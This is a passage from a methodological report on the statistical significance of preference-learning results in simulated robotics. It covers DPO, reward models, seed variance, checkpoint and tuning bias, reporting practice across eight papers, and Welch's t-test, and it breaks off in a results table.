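# Statistical significance and generality of preference-learning gains on simulated robotics tasks

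## How preference learning is tested on simulated robots

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from comparisons between pairs of behaviours instead of from a given reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is a formula that returns a number after every action, and the agent learns by trial and error to make that number as large as possible. For many jobs, nobody knows how to write that formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, and points out that an approximate formula often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. A person who could not write the reward can usually still tell which of two short clips shows the better attempt.

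Preference learning is now best known for its use in language models, but researchers developed it on robots and games and still test new variants on simulated robots, where training takes few resources and performance can be scored exactly. A typical paper proposes a method, trains it and several older ones on a handful of simulated tasks, and reports that the new one performs best. For instance, *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with older ones on ten tasks for a robot arm and four for walking, running or hopping robots.

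### Behaviours and comparisons

A simulated robot moves in small time steps. At each step the control program receives the robot's state (joint angles, speeds and so on) and outputs an action, usually a set of torques for the motors. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, in this field nearly always a neural network. One attempt at the task, from a starting position to the end, is an *episode*. The record of states and actions along the way is a *trajectory*, and a short stretch cut out of it is a *segment*. Christiano and colleagues used segments of 1.5 seconds, which came to between 15 and 60 steps depending on the robot. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode. (Many algorithms train on a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less, but the scores in results tables are normally plain sums.)

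To learn from comparisons, a method needs some assumption about how they come about. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired contests. Write r(A) for the total reward in segment A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose segment A collects 12 points and segment B collects 11. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that the judge will pick A about 73% of the time. The prediction would be 95% for a gap of 3 and 50% for no gap. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

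The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' total rewards, so adding 100 points to every total changes no prediction, and comparisons can never fix the zero point of a reward. The size of the units does matter, because multiplying every reward by ten turns the 73% into near certainty. The model therefore assumes something about how error-prone the judge is, and that assumption may be wrong. Christiano and colleagues adjusted for this by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

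### Two routes from labels to a policy

The older method fits a *reward model*, a network that assigns a reward to each state and action, and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on those rewards. Fitting adjusts the network until the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to its rewards, predicts the labels well. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B.

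In the 2017 system three processes ran side by side. The policy practised and improved against the current reward model, the system cut pairs of segments from that practice and sent them out for comparison, and the reward model kept refitting to all the labels so far. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and chose the pairs on which those models disagreed most, hoping to spend labels where they would teach the most. (By their own account this choice made results worse on some tasks.)

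*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept this design but reduced the number of labels it needed. The agent first explores without labels by seeking out unfamiliar states, so that the first comparisons show more informative behavior than random movement. It also reuses old experience, and the program recomputes the rewards for all of that experience whenever the reward model changes. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched an agent trained on the true reward. It has since become a standard baseline for new methods.

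The direct route skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Its best-known form is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for language models. For each pair, with w the preferred behaviour and l the rejected one, the training minimises

loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] ).

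Here π(w) is the probability that the policy in training gives to the actions in w. For a robot, this is the product of the probabilities at every step, so its logarithm is a sum. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) write it this way for trajectories in simulated robotics in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*. The term π_ref(w) is the same probability under the *reference policy*, a frozen copy from before preference training began. Each ratio measures how much more likely training has made a behaviour, and the difference in square brackets measures whether training has raised the probability of the preferred behaviour more than that of the rejected one. The outer function, −log sigmoid, is the same penalty as the reward model's. The number β sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference. When β is small, the policy has to move a long way from the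 reference before the loss for a pair gets close to zero.

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made w about 7.4 times as likely as before (a log ratio of 2) and l about 0.37 times as likely (a log ratio of −1). The bracket is then 3, β times the bracket is 0.3, and sigmoid(0.3) is 0.574, so the loss is 0.55. The next update pushes w up and l down with a weight of 0.43, the probability still assigned to the wrong answer. That weight shrinks towards zero as the policy comes to order the pair correctly.

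DPO is derived from the goal of maximising reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the reference policy. The best policy for that goal is the reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by a normalising constant. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the starting point. If both behaviours start from the same place, this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry reward difference, which gives the loss above. For a language model, the starting point is the prompt, which both answers share. Robot segments cut from different moments of practice generally begin in different states, so the term does not cancel. Alfano and colleagues avoid this problem by building pairs of trajectories that share a starting state.

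*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that people prefer the segment whose actions fall least short of the best available ones, regardless of the reward those actions collect. Under that assumption, a segment's score is a constant like DPO's β times the summed log probability of its actions, and the segments being compared need not start from the same state. DPO is the special case in which the segments are one step long and share a starting state. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) offers another direct method for control tasks.

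Neither route is clearly better. When learning from camera images, Hejna and colleagues' direct method needed 2.1 million parameters and 10.2 hours, while a rival with a reward model needed 9.6 million and 16.5 hours. However, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, based on work on language models, that DPO copes worse with inputs unlike its training data. PAWS falls somewhere between the two routes, as it learns a score for segments and then imitates recorded behaviour in proportion to that score.

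### MuJoCo and the suites built on it

MuJoCo is a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move when motors, gravity and contact with the ground act on them. A *task* is one simulated robot, its world and one reward formula, and a *suite* is a published collection of tasks. Most of the evidence in this field comes from four suites.

Gym, now maintained by the Farama Foundation as Gymnasium, includes the classic locomotion tasks. Gym's *Hopper* page describes the simplest one to picture, a two-dimensional figure with one leg and four body parts: a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The policy takes 11 numbers as input and sets three torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps but ends early if the hopper falls or leans too far. According to the Farama Foundation, the reward is forward speed plus one point for every step spent upright, minus a small penalty for large torques. A hopper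 that stood still for a whole episode would therefore collect about 1,000 points. Farama Foundation's *Ant* page describes a harder task, in which the policy must coordinate eight powered hinges to move a four-legged torso forward in three dimensions. The other tasks include HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer and Humanoid. Each episode starts from a slightly randomised position.

The DeepMind Control Suite has similar bodies with different rewards, in tasks such as Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk. Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks, in which a simulated Sawyer, an industrial robot arm, faces a table with an object on it. In Door Open, the arm has to reach a door's handle and swing the door open. Researchers usually score Meta-World tasks by success rate rather than return. For Door Open, the success rate is the percentage of attempts in which the door ends up open.

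D4RL is different because it consists of recorded data. Each dataset holds trajectories from policies of a stated quality, and the learner trains only on these, without practising in the simulator. A name like Hopper-Medium-Replay combines a robot with a description of the data, so several datasets can share one robot. Hejna and colleagues report results on four D4RL datasets, but these count as only two tasks by the definition above, because two use Hopper and two use Walker.

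### How the hidden reward makes results measurable

All of these tasks come with a reward, so researchers testing preference learning hide it from the learner. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, sets out this convention explicitly. A program called a *simulated teacher* adds up the hidden reward, known as the *ground-truth reward*, over each of two segments and labels the segment with the larger total as preferred. The learner trains on these labels alone. The experimenter then measures the trained policy's return, or its success rate, on the original task.

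The same reward formula labels the preference pairs and scores the trained agent. The labels are therefore free, quick to produce, exact, and reproducible by anyone. *B-Pref* also includes simulated teachers that make deliberate errors. Recent papers still use reward-based labels. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses total reward to label 2,000 pairs for each of three Meta-World training tasks, and *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) takes its labels from a task reward that the agent cannot observe.

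Some papers base their preference labels less directly on reward. Hejna and colleagues object that if reward arrives only at a goal, two segments that both miss it tie, even when one heads towards the goal and the other away. They instead label segments by how good each action was according to an expert policy trained on the true reward. Taranovic and colleagues similarly prefer the segment whose actions are more probable under their best policy. In both cases the labels still depend indirectly on the true reward, because the expert was trained on it. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) goes further and has a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) compare pictures of the scene.

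The convention only measures how well a method recovers, from a limited number of comparisons, a goal that someone has already written as a formula. The field is motivated by goals that nobody can write down, and for those there is no score to report. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to do backflips from 900 human comparisons collected in under an hour, and the evidence for this result is a video.

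### The 2017 experiment

Most later papers copy the design of Christiano and colleagues' robotics experiment, which used eight MuJoCo tasks from Gym: Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher (an arm that points at a target), and a single and a double pendulum to balance. On each task, Christiano and colleagues trained a policy from 700 human labels and, for comparison, from 350, 700 and 1,400 labels by a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. They also trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on the true reward.

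In the standard Hopper task, an episode ends when the robot falls, which gives the agent a clue that falling matters. To prevent this leak, the researchers replaced early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the labels. They also removed the penalty for large torques, which a person watching a clip cannot see. The human judges were mostly contractors who received a sentence or two of instructions per task. For Hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further right, with height used to break ties.

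Policies trained with 700 labels reportedly performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, and those trained with 1,400 simulated labels performed slightly better. The suggested reason is that the learned reward function also rewards behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did better, apparently because the instructions told the judges to put standing upright first.

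These results were convincing evidence that the method works, but much weaker evidence of differences between methods, which the paper did not claim to measure. Every curve averages five training runs, except the human-feedback curves, which are one run each. For Reacher and Cheetah, the human judge was one of the researchers. The Ant result compares a single run with an average of five, and a single run cannot show how much a second would have differed. Later papers kept this design, with a few methods, a few tasks and a few runs each, but used it to rank methods that all work, which requires finer measurement.

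### Runs and their spread

A *run* is one complete, independent training of a method from its own random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random elements, which include the network's initial weights, the starting positions, the exploratory actions, and which segments the teacher sees. Two runs of the same method on the same task can end with very different scores. Testing one trained policy for a hundred episodes measures that policy's performance precisely, but it still counts as only one run of the method.

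Suppose five runs on Hopper end with returns of 2,100, 2,500, 2,600, 2,900 and 3,400 (invented figures). Their *mean* is 2,700. The *standard deviation* measures how much single runs vary. The runs differ from the mean by −600, −200, −100, 200 and 700, and the squares of these differences add up to 940,000. Dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 485. The *standard error* measures the uncertainty of the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 485 / √5, or 217. More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because the standard deviation is a property of the method on the task.

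A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true mean in 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment. For five runs, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, it extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, here from about 2,100 to 3,300. The usual rule of two standard errors gives 2,270 to 3,130, but with only five runs that rule captures the true mean about 88% of the time.

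Published tables usually give a mean followed by ± and a second number, but papers differ in what the second number measures. Lee and colleagues report the standard deviation over ten runs for PEBBLE, while Taranovic and colleagues report two standard errors, also over ten runs. In the second format, one version of PAWS scores 74 ± 4 on Meta-World's Sweep Into task with 500 labels. That implies a standard error of 2 and a standard deviation of about 6, so the same result would be 74 ± 6 in the PEBBLE format. The gap between the formats would be smaller with five runs and much larger with fifty.

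The PAWS results also show that a higher average doesn't by itself establish that a gain is real on the tested tasks or that it holds on others. With only 50 labels per task, the Transformer version (named after the type of network it uses) averages 51.6% success over ten Meta-World tasks, against 46.2% for plain imitation of the recorded behaviour. It leads by 94% to 69% on Window Close but trails by 44% to 54% on Drawer Open. Chance may have produced some of these differences. Statistical tests and more runs help assess whether they would recur if someone retrained every method with new seeds. Even if the differences are real, the average gain might not hold on ten other tasks, and more runs on the same ten can't show whether it would.

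## How a reported score is produced

Suppose a results table lists a score of 74 for a new method on some task and 66 for an older one. To get these scores, researchers chose settings for each method, trained it several times, chose when during training to test it, ran test episodes and converted the returns to a convenient scale. Any of these steps can change a score by eight points, so it helps to know how the scores were produced before asking whether the difference is significant.

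### What changes between runs

The random elements of a run can vary separately. They include the starting weights of the policy and the reward model, the policy's actions, the segments compared, any errors in the labels, the starting positions of test episodes and, for methods that learn from recordings, the recorded dataset. Two reward models can fit the same labels and still predict different rewards for behaviour that no label covers. In a system like PEBBLE, the effects of these elements compound because the policy and the reward model keep changing each other.

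The spread in a results table reflects only what the researchers varied between runs. If every run uses the same recorded dataset, the spread doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a different recording. The spread can also combine sources of variation that a reader might want to separate. When Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on human preferences, each of the ten runs learned from 50 comparisons by a different person. The ± therefore includes differences between both seeds and people, and readers can't tell from it which contributes more.

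Evaluation episodes are the cheapest thing to repeat, which makes it tempting to count them as results. Write s_run for the spread of true performance between trained policies, s_ep for the spread between episodes of one policy, n for the number of runs and m for the number of episodes per run. Then

standard error of the mean = √( s_run² / n + s_ep² / (n × m) ).

More episodes per run shrink only the second term. If s_run is 485, the standard deviation in the earlier Hopper example, and s_ep is 600, then testing one trained policy for 100 episodes and treating these as 100 results gives a standard error of 60. That is a reasonable measure of uncertainty about this particular policy. As an estimate of what the method achieves, however, the same average has a standard error of 489, because another seed would have produced another policy. Splitting the 100 episodes across five runs lowers the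 standard error to 225, and splitting them across ten runs lowers it to 165. With five runs, increasing the episodes per run from 20 to 100 lowers the standard error only from 225 to 219.

An extreme case of variation between training runs comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of standard learning algorithms and kept the versions that scored best. On Meta-World's Pick Place task, three runs of one such version ended with returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, each already an average over 20 episodes. Another thousand episodes of the first policy would only have confirmed that it had learned nothing, and would have given no information about the second.

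### Putting returns on a common scale

A return of 3,000 is good on Hopper and poor on HalfCheetah, so most papers rescale returns before they compare or average tasks. Lee and colleagues divide by the performance of an agent that learned from the true reward in their B-Pref benchmark:

normalised return = average return with preferences / average return with the ground-truth reward.

A value of 0.8 means that the preference-trained agent collects 80% as much reward as an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This measure suits the field because it compares learning from labels with learning from the reward that produced them. Scores can exceed 1. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) carries preferences over from earlier tasks to new ones and reports that its agents sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. It attributes this to the head start from the earlier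 tasks.

The denominator is also an experimental result with its own uncertainty. If the reference agent averages 900, a return of 720 becomes 0.80. If repeating the reference runs gave an average of 945, the same return would become 0.76. Such a shift changes how close methods appear to be to the target, but not their order on that task, as long as they all share one reference.

Ratios also need a meaningful zero. On Reacher the reward is mostly a penalty for distance from the target, so returns are negative. If a method has a return of −10 and the reference agent has −5, the ratio is 2, which makes the worse agent look twice as good. The DeepMind Control tasks in B-Pref don't have this problem because their returns run from 0 to 1,000 by design. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports such returns as they are.

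D4RL fixes both ends of the scale:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

Here "random" is a policy that acts at random, and "expert" is a reference policy trained to perform well. If the random policy's return on Reacher is −45 and the expert's is −5, a return of −10 scores 87.5. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this type of score for a method that chooses which recorded segments to compare, and the method scores 102.2 on Meta-World's Push Wall task.

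Neither formula removes oddities in the reward itself. On Hopper, a policy earns about 1,000 points for standing still, although the task is to move forward. If the expert scores 3,200 and a random policy scores 20, those 1,000 points become 0.31 on the ratio scale and 31 on the D4RL scale.

Meta-World's success rate is easy to interpret and needs no reference agent, but it ignores near misses and how the arm moved. It is also coarse, since with 25 test episodes it can only change in steps of four percentage points. With that many episodes, the standard error is ten points for a policy that succeeds half the time.

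Numbers from the same suite can therefore look comparable when they are not. PAWS reaches 74 on Sweep Into with 500 labels, and OPRIDE reaches 71.6 on the task of the same name with ten labels. The PAWS score is the percentage of successful episodes, while the OPRIDE score is a normalised return, which an arm can collect partly by getting close to the goal. The two papers also use different datasets, so the 2.4-point difference is not meaningful.

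### Final, average or best checkpoint

A policy changes throughout training, and researchers test saved copies of it, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals. Suppose ten checkpoints from one run, each tested on 25 episodes, have success rates of 40, 56, 64, 72, 60, 68, 76, 60, 68 and 56%. The score reported for that run could be 56% (the final checkpoint), about 66% (the average of the last five) or 76% (the best checkpoint).

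The final checkpoint's score measures how well a policy performs after training for a fixed time. This score is noisy because it comes from one test, and the policy may have been in a temporary dip when training stopped. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints reduces both kinds of noise. Like using the final checkpoint, it involves no choice based on the scores, provided that the researchers fix the number of checkpoints in advance. However, the average describes the late part of training rather than any single policy that one could deploy.

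The best checkpoint's score tends to overstate its true success rate. In the invented series, every score after the first is consistent with a policy whose true success rate stayed at 64%. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time, a test of 25 episodes has a standard error of 9.8 points, and the best of ten such tests will average about 75%. Some peaks in a real curve do reflect better policies, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish those from lucky tests.

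Smoothing a curve before taking its peak greatly reduces the upward bias in the reported score. Taranovic and colleagues run 25 episodes at each evaluation point, average eight neighbouring points and report the peak of the smoothed curve, a procedure they take from Hejna and colleagues. Each smoothed value rests on 200 episodes, which cuts the standard error for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from 9.8 to 3.5 points. With 40 evaluation points, which make five separate groups of eight, the peak would average at least 64%. If the curve is an average over ten runs, the excess falls from about four points to a little over one.

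Applying the same procedure to all methods cancels part of the bias, but it cancels all of it only if their learning curves are equally noisy. A method that swings between 50% and 70% gains more from being scored at its peak than one that stays at 60%, so the procedure favours unstable training even though instability is a real disadvantage. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* uses the best checkpoint to score its baseline, an agent trained from scratch on the true reward for 1,000 episodes. This biases the comparison towards the baseline, so it can't explain the new method's lead.

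Choosing the best checkpoint raises a further problem for preference learning, because it requires the ground-truth reward or success signal, which the learner is supposed to do without. In a real application, somebody would have to choose the checkpoint from preferences or by watching the robot. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes would remove the part of the bias that comes from lucky test results, but the choice would still depend on information that a user lacks.

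### Tuning and the best of many

*Hyperparameters* are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, the network size or β in DPO. Researchers usually try several values and keep those that work best. This causes the same problem on a larger scale, because each candidate's score is noisy and researchers select the highest.

A small simulation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on Hopper and none of them makes any difference, so every setting has a true mean return of 2,700. Single runs have a standard deviation of 485, so the average of three runs per setting has a standard error of 280. The simulation draws 20 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 2,700 and standard deviation 280, keeps the largest, and repeats this many times. The largest number averages about 3,220. The table gives the same average for other cases.

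| Settings tried | Best average, 3 runs per setting | Best average, 10 runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 3,030 | 2,880 |
| 20 | 3,220 | 2,990 |
| 100 | 3,400 | 3,080 |

Now suppose the researcher tries 20 settings for the new method but runs the baseline three times, only at its published settings. The new method will appear to lead by about 520 points even if the two are equally good. If the researcher tries five settings for the baseline, the false lead shrinks to about 200 points. Trying the same number of settings for both removes the false lead on average if their scores are equally noisy, but both scores will still be too high.

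In practice, some settings really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true means of the 20 settings vary as much as the noise does (a spread of 280 each), the winner's average score will be about 3,440 and its true mean about 3,070, so half of its apparent advantage over a typical setting is real. The standard remedy is to choose the setting with one group of seeds, then run the winner again on new seeds and report only those runs. This takes little compute compared with the search.

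Published preference-learning papers handle tuning differently. Lee and colleagues optimised every hyperparameter of every algorithm separately for each B-Pref environment. This is even-handed, but the resulting scores reflect both the method and a hyperparameter search on the same task. A user without a reward function could not run that search, because they would have no score for comparing settings. Wang and colleagues instead held all hyperparameters constant across their experiments.

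The main setting in PAWS controls what share of the labelled segments effectively counts in an update. Taranovic and colleagues set it to 10% for all Meta-World tasks and 30% for all locomotion tasks. They ran the baselines at the values that Hejna and colleagues recommend. Those values come from work in which poor behaviour was expert behaviour with random noise added to the actions, whereas the PAWS data come from four policies of different skill. This difference may have put the baselines at a disadvantage. However, the PAWS setting doesn't look fully tuned either. Tests on three of the ten Meta-World tasks favoured 10% with 500 labels but a much larger value with 50 labels, and PAWS kept 10% for both.

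Yang and colleagues tested different weights for the preference loss in their method, FB-PbRL, on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. A weight of 100 gave the strongest and most stable results, and they used it in all experiments. Both tasks are among the 16 in the main results table, so their scores are not independent of the choice of weight. This choice probably does not explain much of the overall result, because the method led by several hundred points on many of the other tasks.

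### Baselines differ even under the same name

A baseline's score can depend more on its code than on its tuning. Li and colleagues ran two implementations of SAC (Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that many preference methods also use) with the same network size and hyperparameters. On HalfCheetah, their own version averaged 5,094 and a public version, CleanRL, averaged 11,002. The language model's search raised the average of Li and colleagues' version to 9,054, a gain of 78%, but this was still 18% below unmodified CleanRL.

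Li and colleagues also ran the search on nine locomotion tasks, starting from both their own code and public code on each. The median gain was 20% from their own code and 2.6% from the public code. Six of the nine gains over the public code were smaller than the combined spread between runs (the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations). These results are from ordinary reinforcement learning, but a preference-learning paper that uses a weak implementation of PEBBLE as its baseline would also report an inflated gain.

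A baseline may also be weak because the test leaves out data it needs. DPPO, the direct method of An and colleagues, is designed to use a large set of unlabelled trajectories alongside the preferences. Without that set it reached only 9% success on Sweep Into with 500 labels, so Taranovic and colleagues left it out of their main tables. Copying numbers from earlier papers avoids unfair reruns but introduces differences in protocol. Yang and colleagues took the DPPO results on one robot-hand task from the original paper and the results of four other methods from a third group, but reran the method on which their own is based.

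### Selected programs, scored again

Li and colleagues trained the winning program from each search a second time, which gives a rare direct look at selection bias. Each search had a budget of 240 candidate programs, of which about 230 remained after duplicates were removed. They trained each of these for 50,000 steps with one seed. Around 18 went on to 200,000 steps with two seeds. The best five got full-length training with three seeds, and the highest-scoring of those won.

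For nine winning programs, based on the algorithms PPO and DQN, the system had saved only the score that got them selected, so Li and colleagues trained them again under the same protocol. Seven scored lower the second time, by between 0.001 and 0.071 on a scale where 1 is roughly the top score, and two scored higher. On Hopper, where that scale divides the return by 4,000, a drop of 0.071 would be 284 points. The paper reports the second set of scores and explains that the first set is biased upwards.

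The effect is in the direction the simulation predicts, but nine cases are too few to prove it by themselves, since nine coin tosses give seven or more heads about 9% of the time. Its modest size also makes sense. The search began with some 230 candidates, but luck in the short early runs doesn't carry over into the full-length score, so the final number is the best of only five. Scoring all the candidates at full length and reporting the highest would have produced a larger bias.

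The protocol uses the seeds 0, 42 and 123 for full-length training, yet the second round produced different scores, so fixing the seed evidently does not guarantee the same outcome. The likely reason is that graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences this causes grow over a million steps.

### When a run either works or fails

An average can be misleading even without selection, as in MountainCar, one of the nine cases. In this simple control task, which is not part of MuJoCo, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each step subtracts one point and an episode ends after 200 steps, so a car that never reaches the top gets exactly −200. The program from the search either solved the task, with a return of about −130, or failed completely.

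An early test with three seeds happened to include two failures and averaged −178.6. Li and colleagues then trained the same program with ten seeds. Eight runs reached the goal and two failed, averaging −144.9. No single run needs to be near that average, and with only three runs the average depends mostly on how many fail. If the true success rate is 80%, three runs will include no failures 51% of the time (averaging about −131), one failure 38% of the time (about −154) and two or more about 10% of the time (about −177 or worse). It is clearer to report that the new program solved the task in eight of ten runs and the original in none.

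Normalisation hides this result almost completely. On the MountainCar scale, the worst possible return, −200, becomes 0.908, and the average of −144.9 becomes 0.937. A change from never solving the task to usually solving it appears as a gain of 0.029, which a reader could easily take for noise. Li and colleagues note this problem and rely on the count of successes instead.

Meta-World tasks can behave in the same way. On Peg Insert Side, the original program had returns of 26, 5 and 3,425 in its three runs, and the new one had 4,607, 3 and 4,617. The gain in the table is 167%, because two of the three runs succeeded instead of one. On Push, the new program's returns were 240, 4,459 and 776, against about 5 for every run of the original, and the improvement in the table is a factor of 363. The new program learned something in each run, but the factor is that large mostly because the original's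 returns were so close to zero. For results like these, a list of the individual scores is more informative than a mean with a ±.

### Reporting practice in eight papers

The table below compares how eight preference-learning papers report their main results. The papers by Christiano and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues are included because later work follows their design. The other six date from 2026, and each tests preference learning on simulated robots. These six came from a search for recent work, not a random sample, so the table gives examples of current practice rather than a full survey. The entries are based on each paper's main text, so a detail listed as not stated may appear in an appendix.

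| Paper | Tasks | Runs | Meaning of ± or error bars | Score taken from | Test or interval | Rule for highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 8 Gym robots | 5 (1 with human labels) | none | learning curves | none | no results table |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref, 2021 | 2 DeepMind Control, 2 Meta-World | 10 | 95% confidence interval | performance "at convergence" | interval, no test | results in figures |
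| Taranovic and colleagues, PAWS | 10 Meta-World, 4 locomotion | 10 | two standard errors | peak of smoothed curve | none | best mean |
| Yang and colleagues, FB-PbRL | 16 DeepMind Control, 3 human-labelled datasets | 5 | standard deviation | not stated | none | best and second-best mean |
| Yang and colleagues, OPRIDE | 10 Meta-World, 6 AntMaze datasets | 5 | not stated | not stated | none | not stated |
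| Wang and colleagues, PrefO2O | 5 Meta-World, 2 Robosuite, 1 DeepMind Control | 5 | standard deviation (label accuracy) | learning curves | none | results in figures |
| *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* | 4 ManiSkill, 4 Meta-World | 3 | standard deviation in figures, none in tables | not stated | none | highest accuracy on altered tasks |
| *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* | DarkRoom navigation, Meta-World Reach | not stated | not stated | best checkpoint for the SAC baseline | none | results in figures |

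None of the eight papers reports a significance test for its main comparison, and only B-Pref gives confidence intervals. The wording often suggests stronger evidence. OPRIDE's abstract says that the method "significantly outperforms" earlier ones, but without a test this can only mean "by a lot". Wang and colleagues say that they used five seeds "to ensure statistical robustness", but whether five are enough depends on the size of the difference and the spread between runs.

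The ± column matters most when readers compare papers, because papers use it for different measures of spread. FB-PbRL's 920 ± 31 on the DeepMind Control task Cheetah-walk seems to vary twice as much as PAWS's 882 ± 16 on Ant, but the standard deviations are 31 and about 25. Papers also calculate standard deviation in two ways. Li and colleagues divide the sum of squared differences from the mean by the number of runs, while this report divides it by one less than that number. With three runs, their method gives a standard deviation 18% smaller than this report's.

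OPRIDE reports 71.6 ± 0.1 on Sweep Into and 79.0 ± 0.2 on Peg Insert Side, each averaged over five seeds, but does not define the ±. PAWS reports standard deviations of roughly five or six points on the same two tasks with 500 labels. The scales and datasets differ, so the numbers need not match, but it would be surprising if five complete training runs agreed to within a fraction of a point on tasks like these. The individual scores for each seed would show whether they did.

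Highlighting the best result can make it look more certain than it is. In the PAWS table, colour marks the best mean for each task and number of labels. On Push Back with 50 labels, the best mean is 26%, and three of the older methods, including plain imitation, score 25%. Each of these means has an uncertainty of between two and seven points, so the colour gives no reason to expect the same method to come first if someone trained them all again.

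## Testing a difference on one task

Suppose again that a new method scores 74 on a task and an older one scores 66, and that the researchers tuned, trained and scored both in the same way. The eight-point gap could still be luck, because other seeds would have given different averages. A significance test compares the gap with the variation between runs and calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least that large.

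### The null hypothesis and the two kinds of error

The test starts from the *null hypothesis* that both methods have the same true mean on the task, the average they would reach over unlimited runs. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers call a difference *significant* if the p-value is below a level they set in advance, nearly always 0.05. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction. A one-sided test counts only those that favour the new method, which halves the p-value when the new method is ahead. The p-values below are two-sided unless otherwise noted.

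If each method's scores have a standard deviation of six points across runs, the gap between 74 and 66 has a p-value of 0.18 with three runs per method, 0.07 with five and 0.008 with ten. Only the result with ten runs is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

A test can give a significant result when the methods are equally good (a *false positive*) or fail to detect a real difference (a *false negative*). At the 0.05 level, 5% of comparisons between equally good methods should give a false positive. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses that difference one time in five.

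A p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean there is a 5% chance the null hypothesis is true. Imagine 100 new methods, of which 20 improve on the baseline by one standard deviation and 80 make no difference. With five runs each, a test detects about five of the 20 real improvements, and about two of the other 80 methods also come out significantly better by chance. More than a quarter of the significant improvements are false positives, because the test has low power and misses most of the real ones.

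### Welch's t-test on published scores

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that the two methods have the same spread. It needs only each method's mean, standard deviation and number of runs, so a reader can often apply it to a published table:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ ).

Here s is the standard deviation and n the number of runs. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error of the difference, so t measures the gap in standard errors. How large t has to be depends on the *degrees of freedom*, which reflect how well the data pin down the spread:

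degrees of freedom = ( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )² / [ (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ].

With five runs per method, the test has between 4 and 8 degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold for t is 2.78 at 4 degrees of freedom and 2.31 at 8, and it falls towards 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

An and colleagues report five runs per method, with ± as the standard deviation, for their direct method DPPO and several others on six D4RL datasets. One rival, PT+IQL, fits a reward model with a Transformer network and then trains a policy on the learned rewards. On Hopper-Medium-Replay, DPPO scores 73.2 ± 4.7 and PT+IQL scores 59.7 ± 25.8, so

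t = (73.2 − 59.7) / √( 4.7²/5 + 25.8²/5 ) = 13.5 / 11.7 = 1.15.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from PT+IQL's five runs, which leaves only 4.3 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.71. The p-value is 0.31, so two equally good methods with this much spread would differ by 13.5 points or more in nearly a third of such experiments. The table shows the same calculation for all six datasets.

| Dataset | DPPO | PT+IQL | Difference | 95% interval for the difference | t | Degrees of freedom | p |
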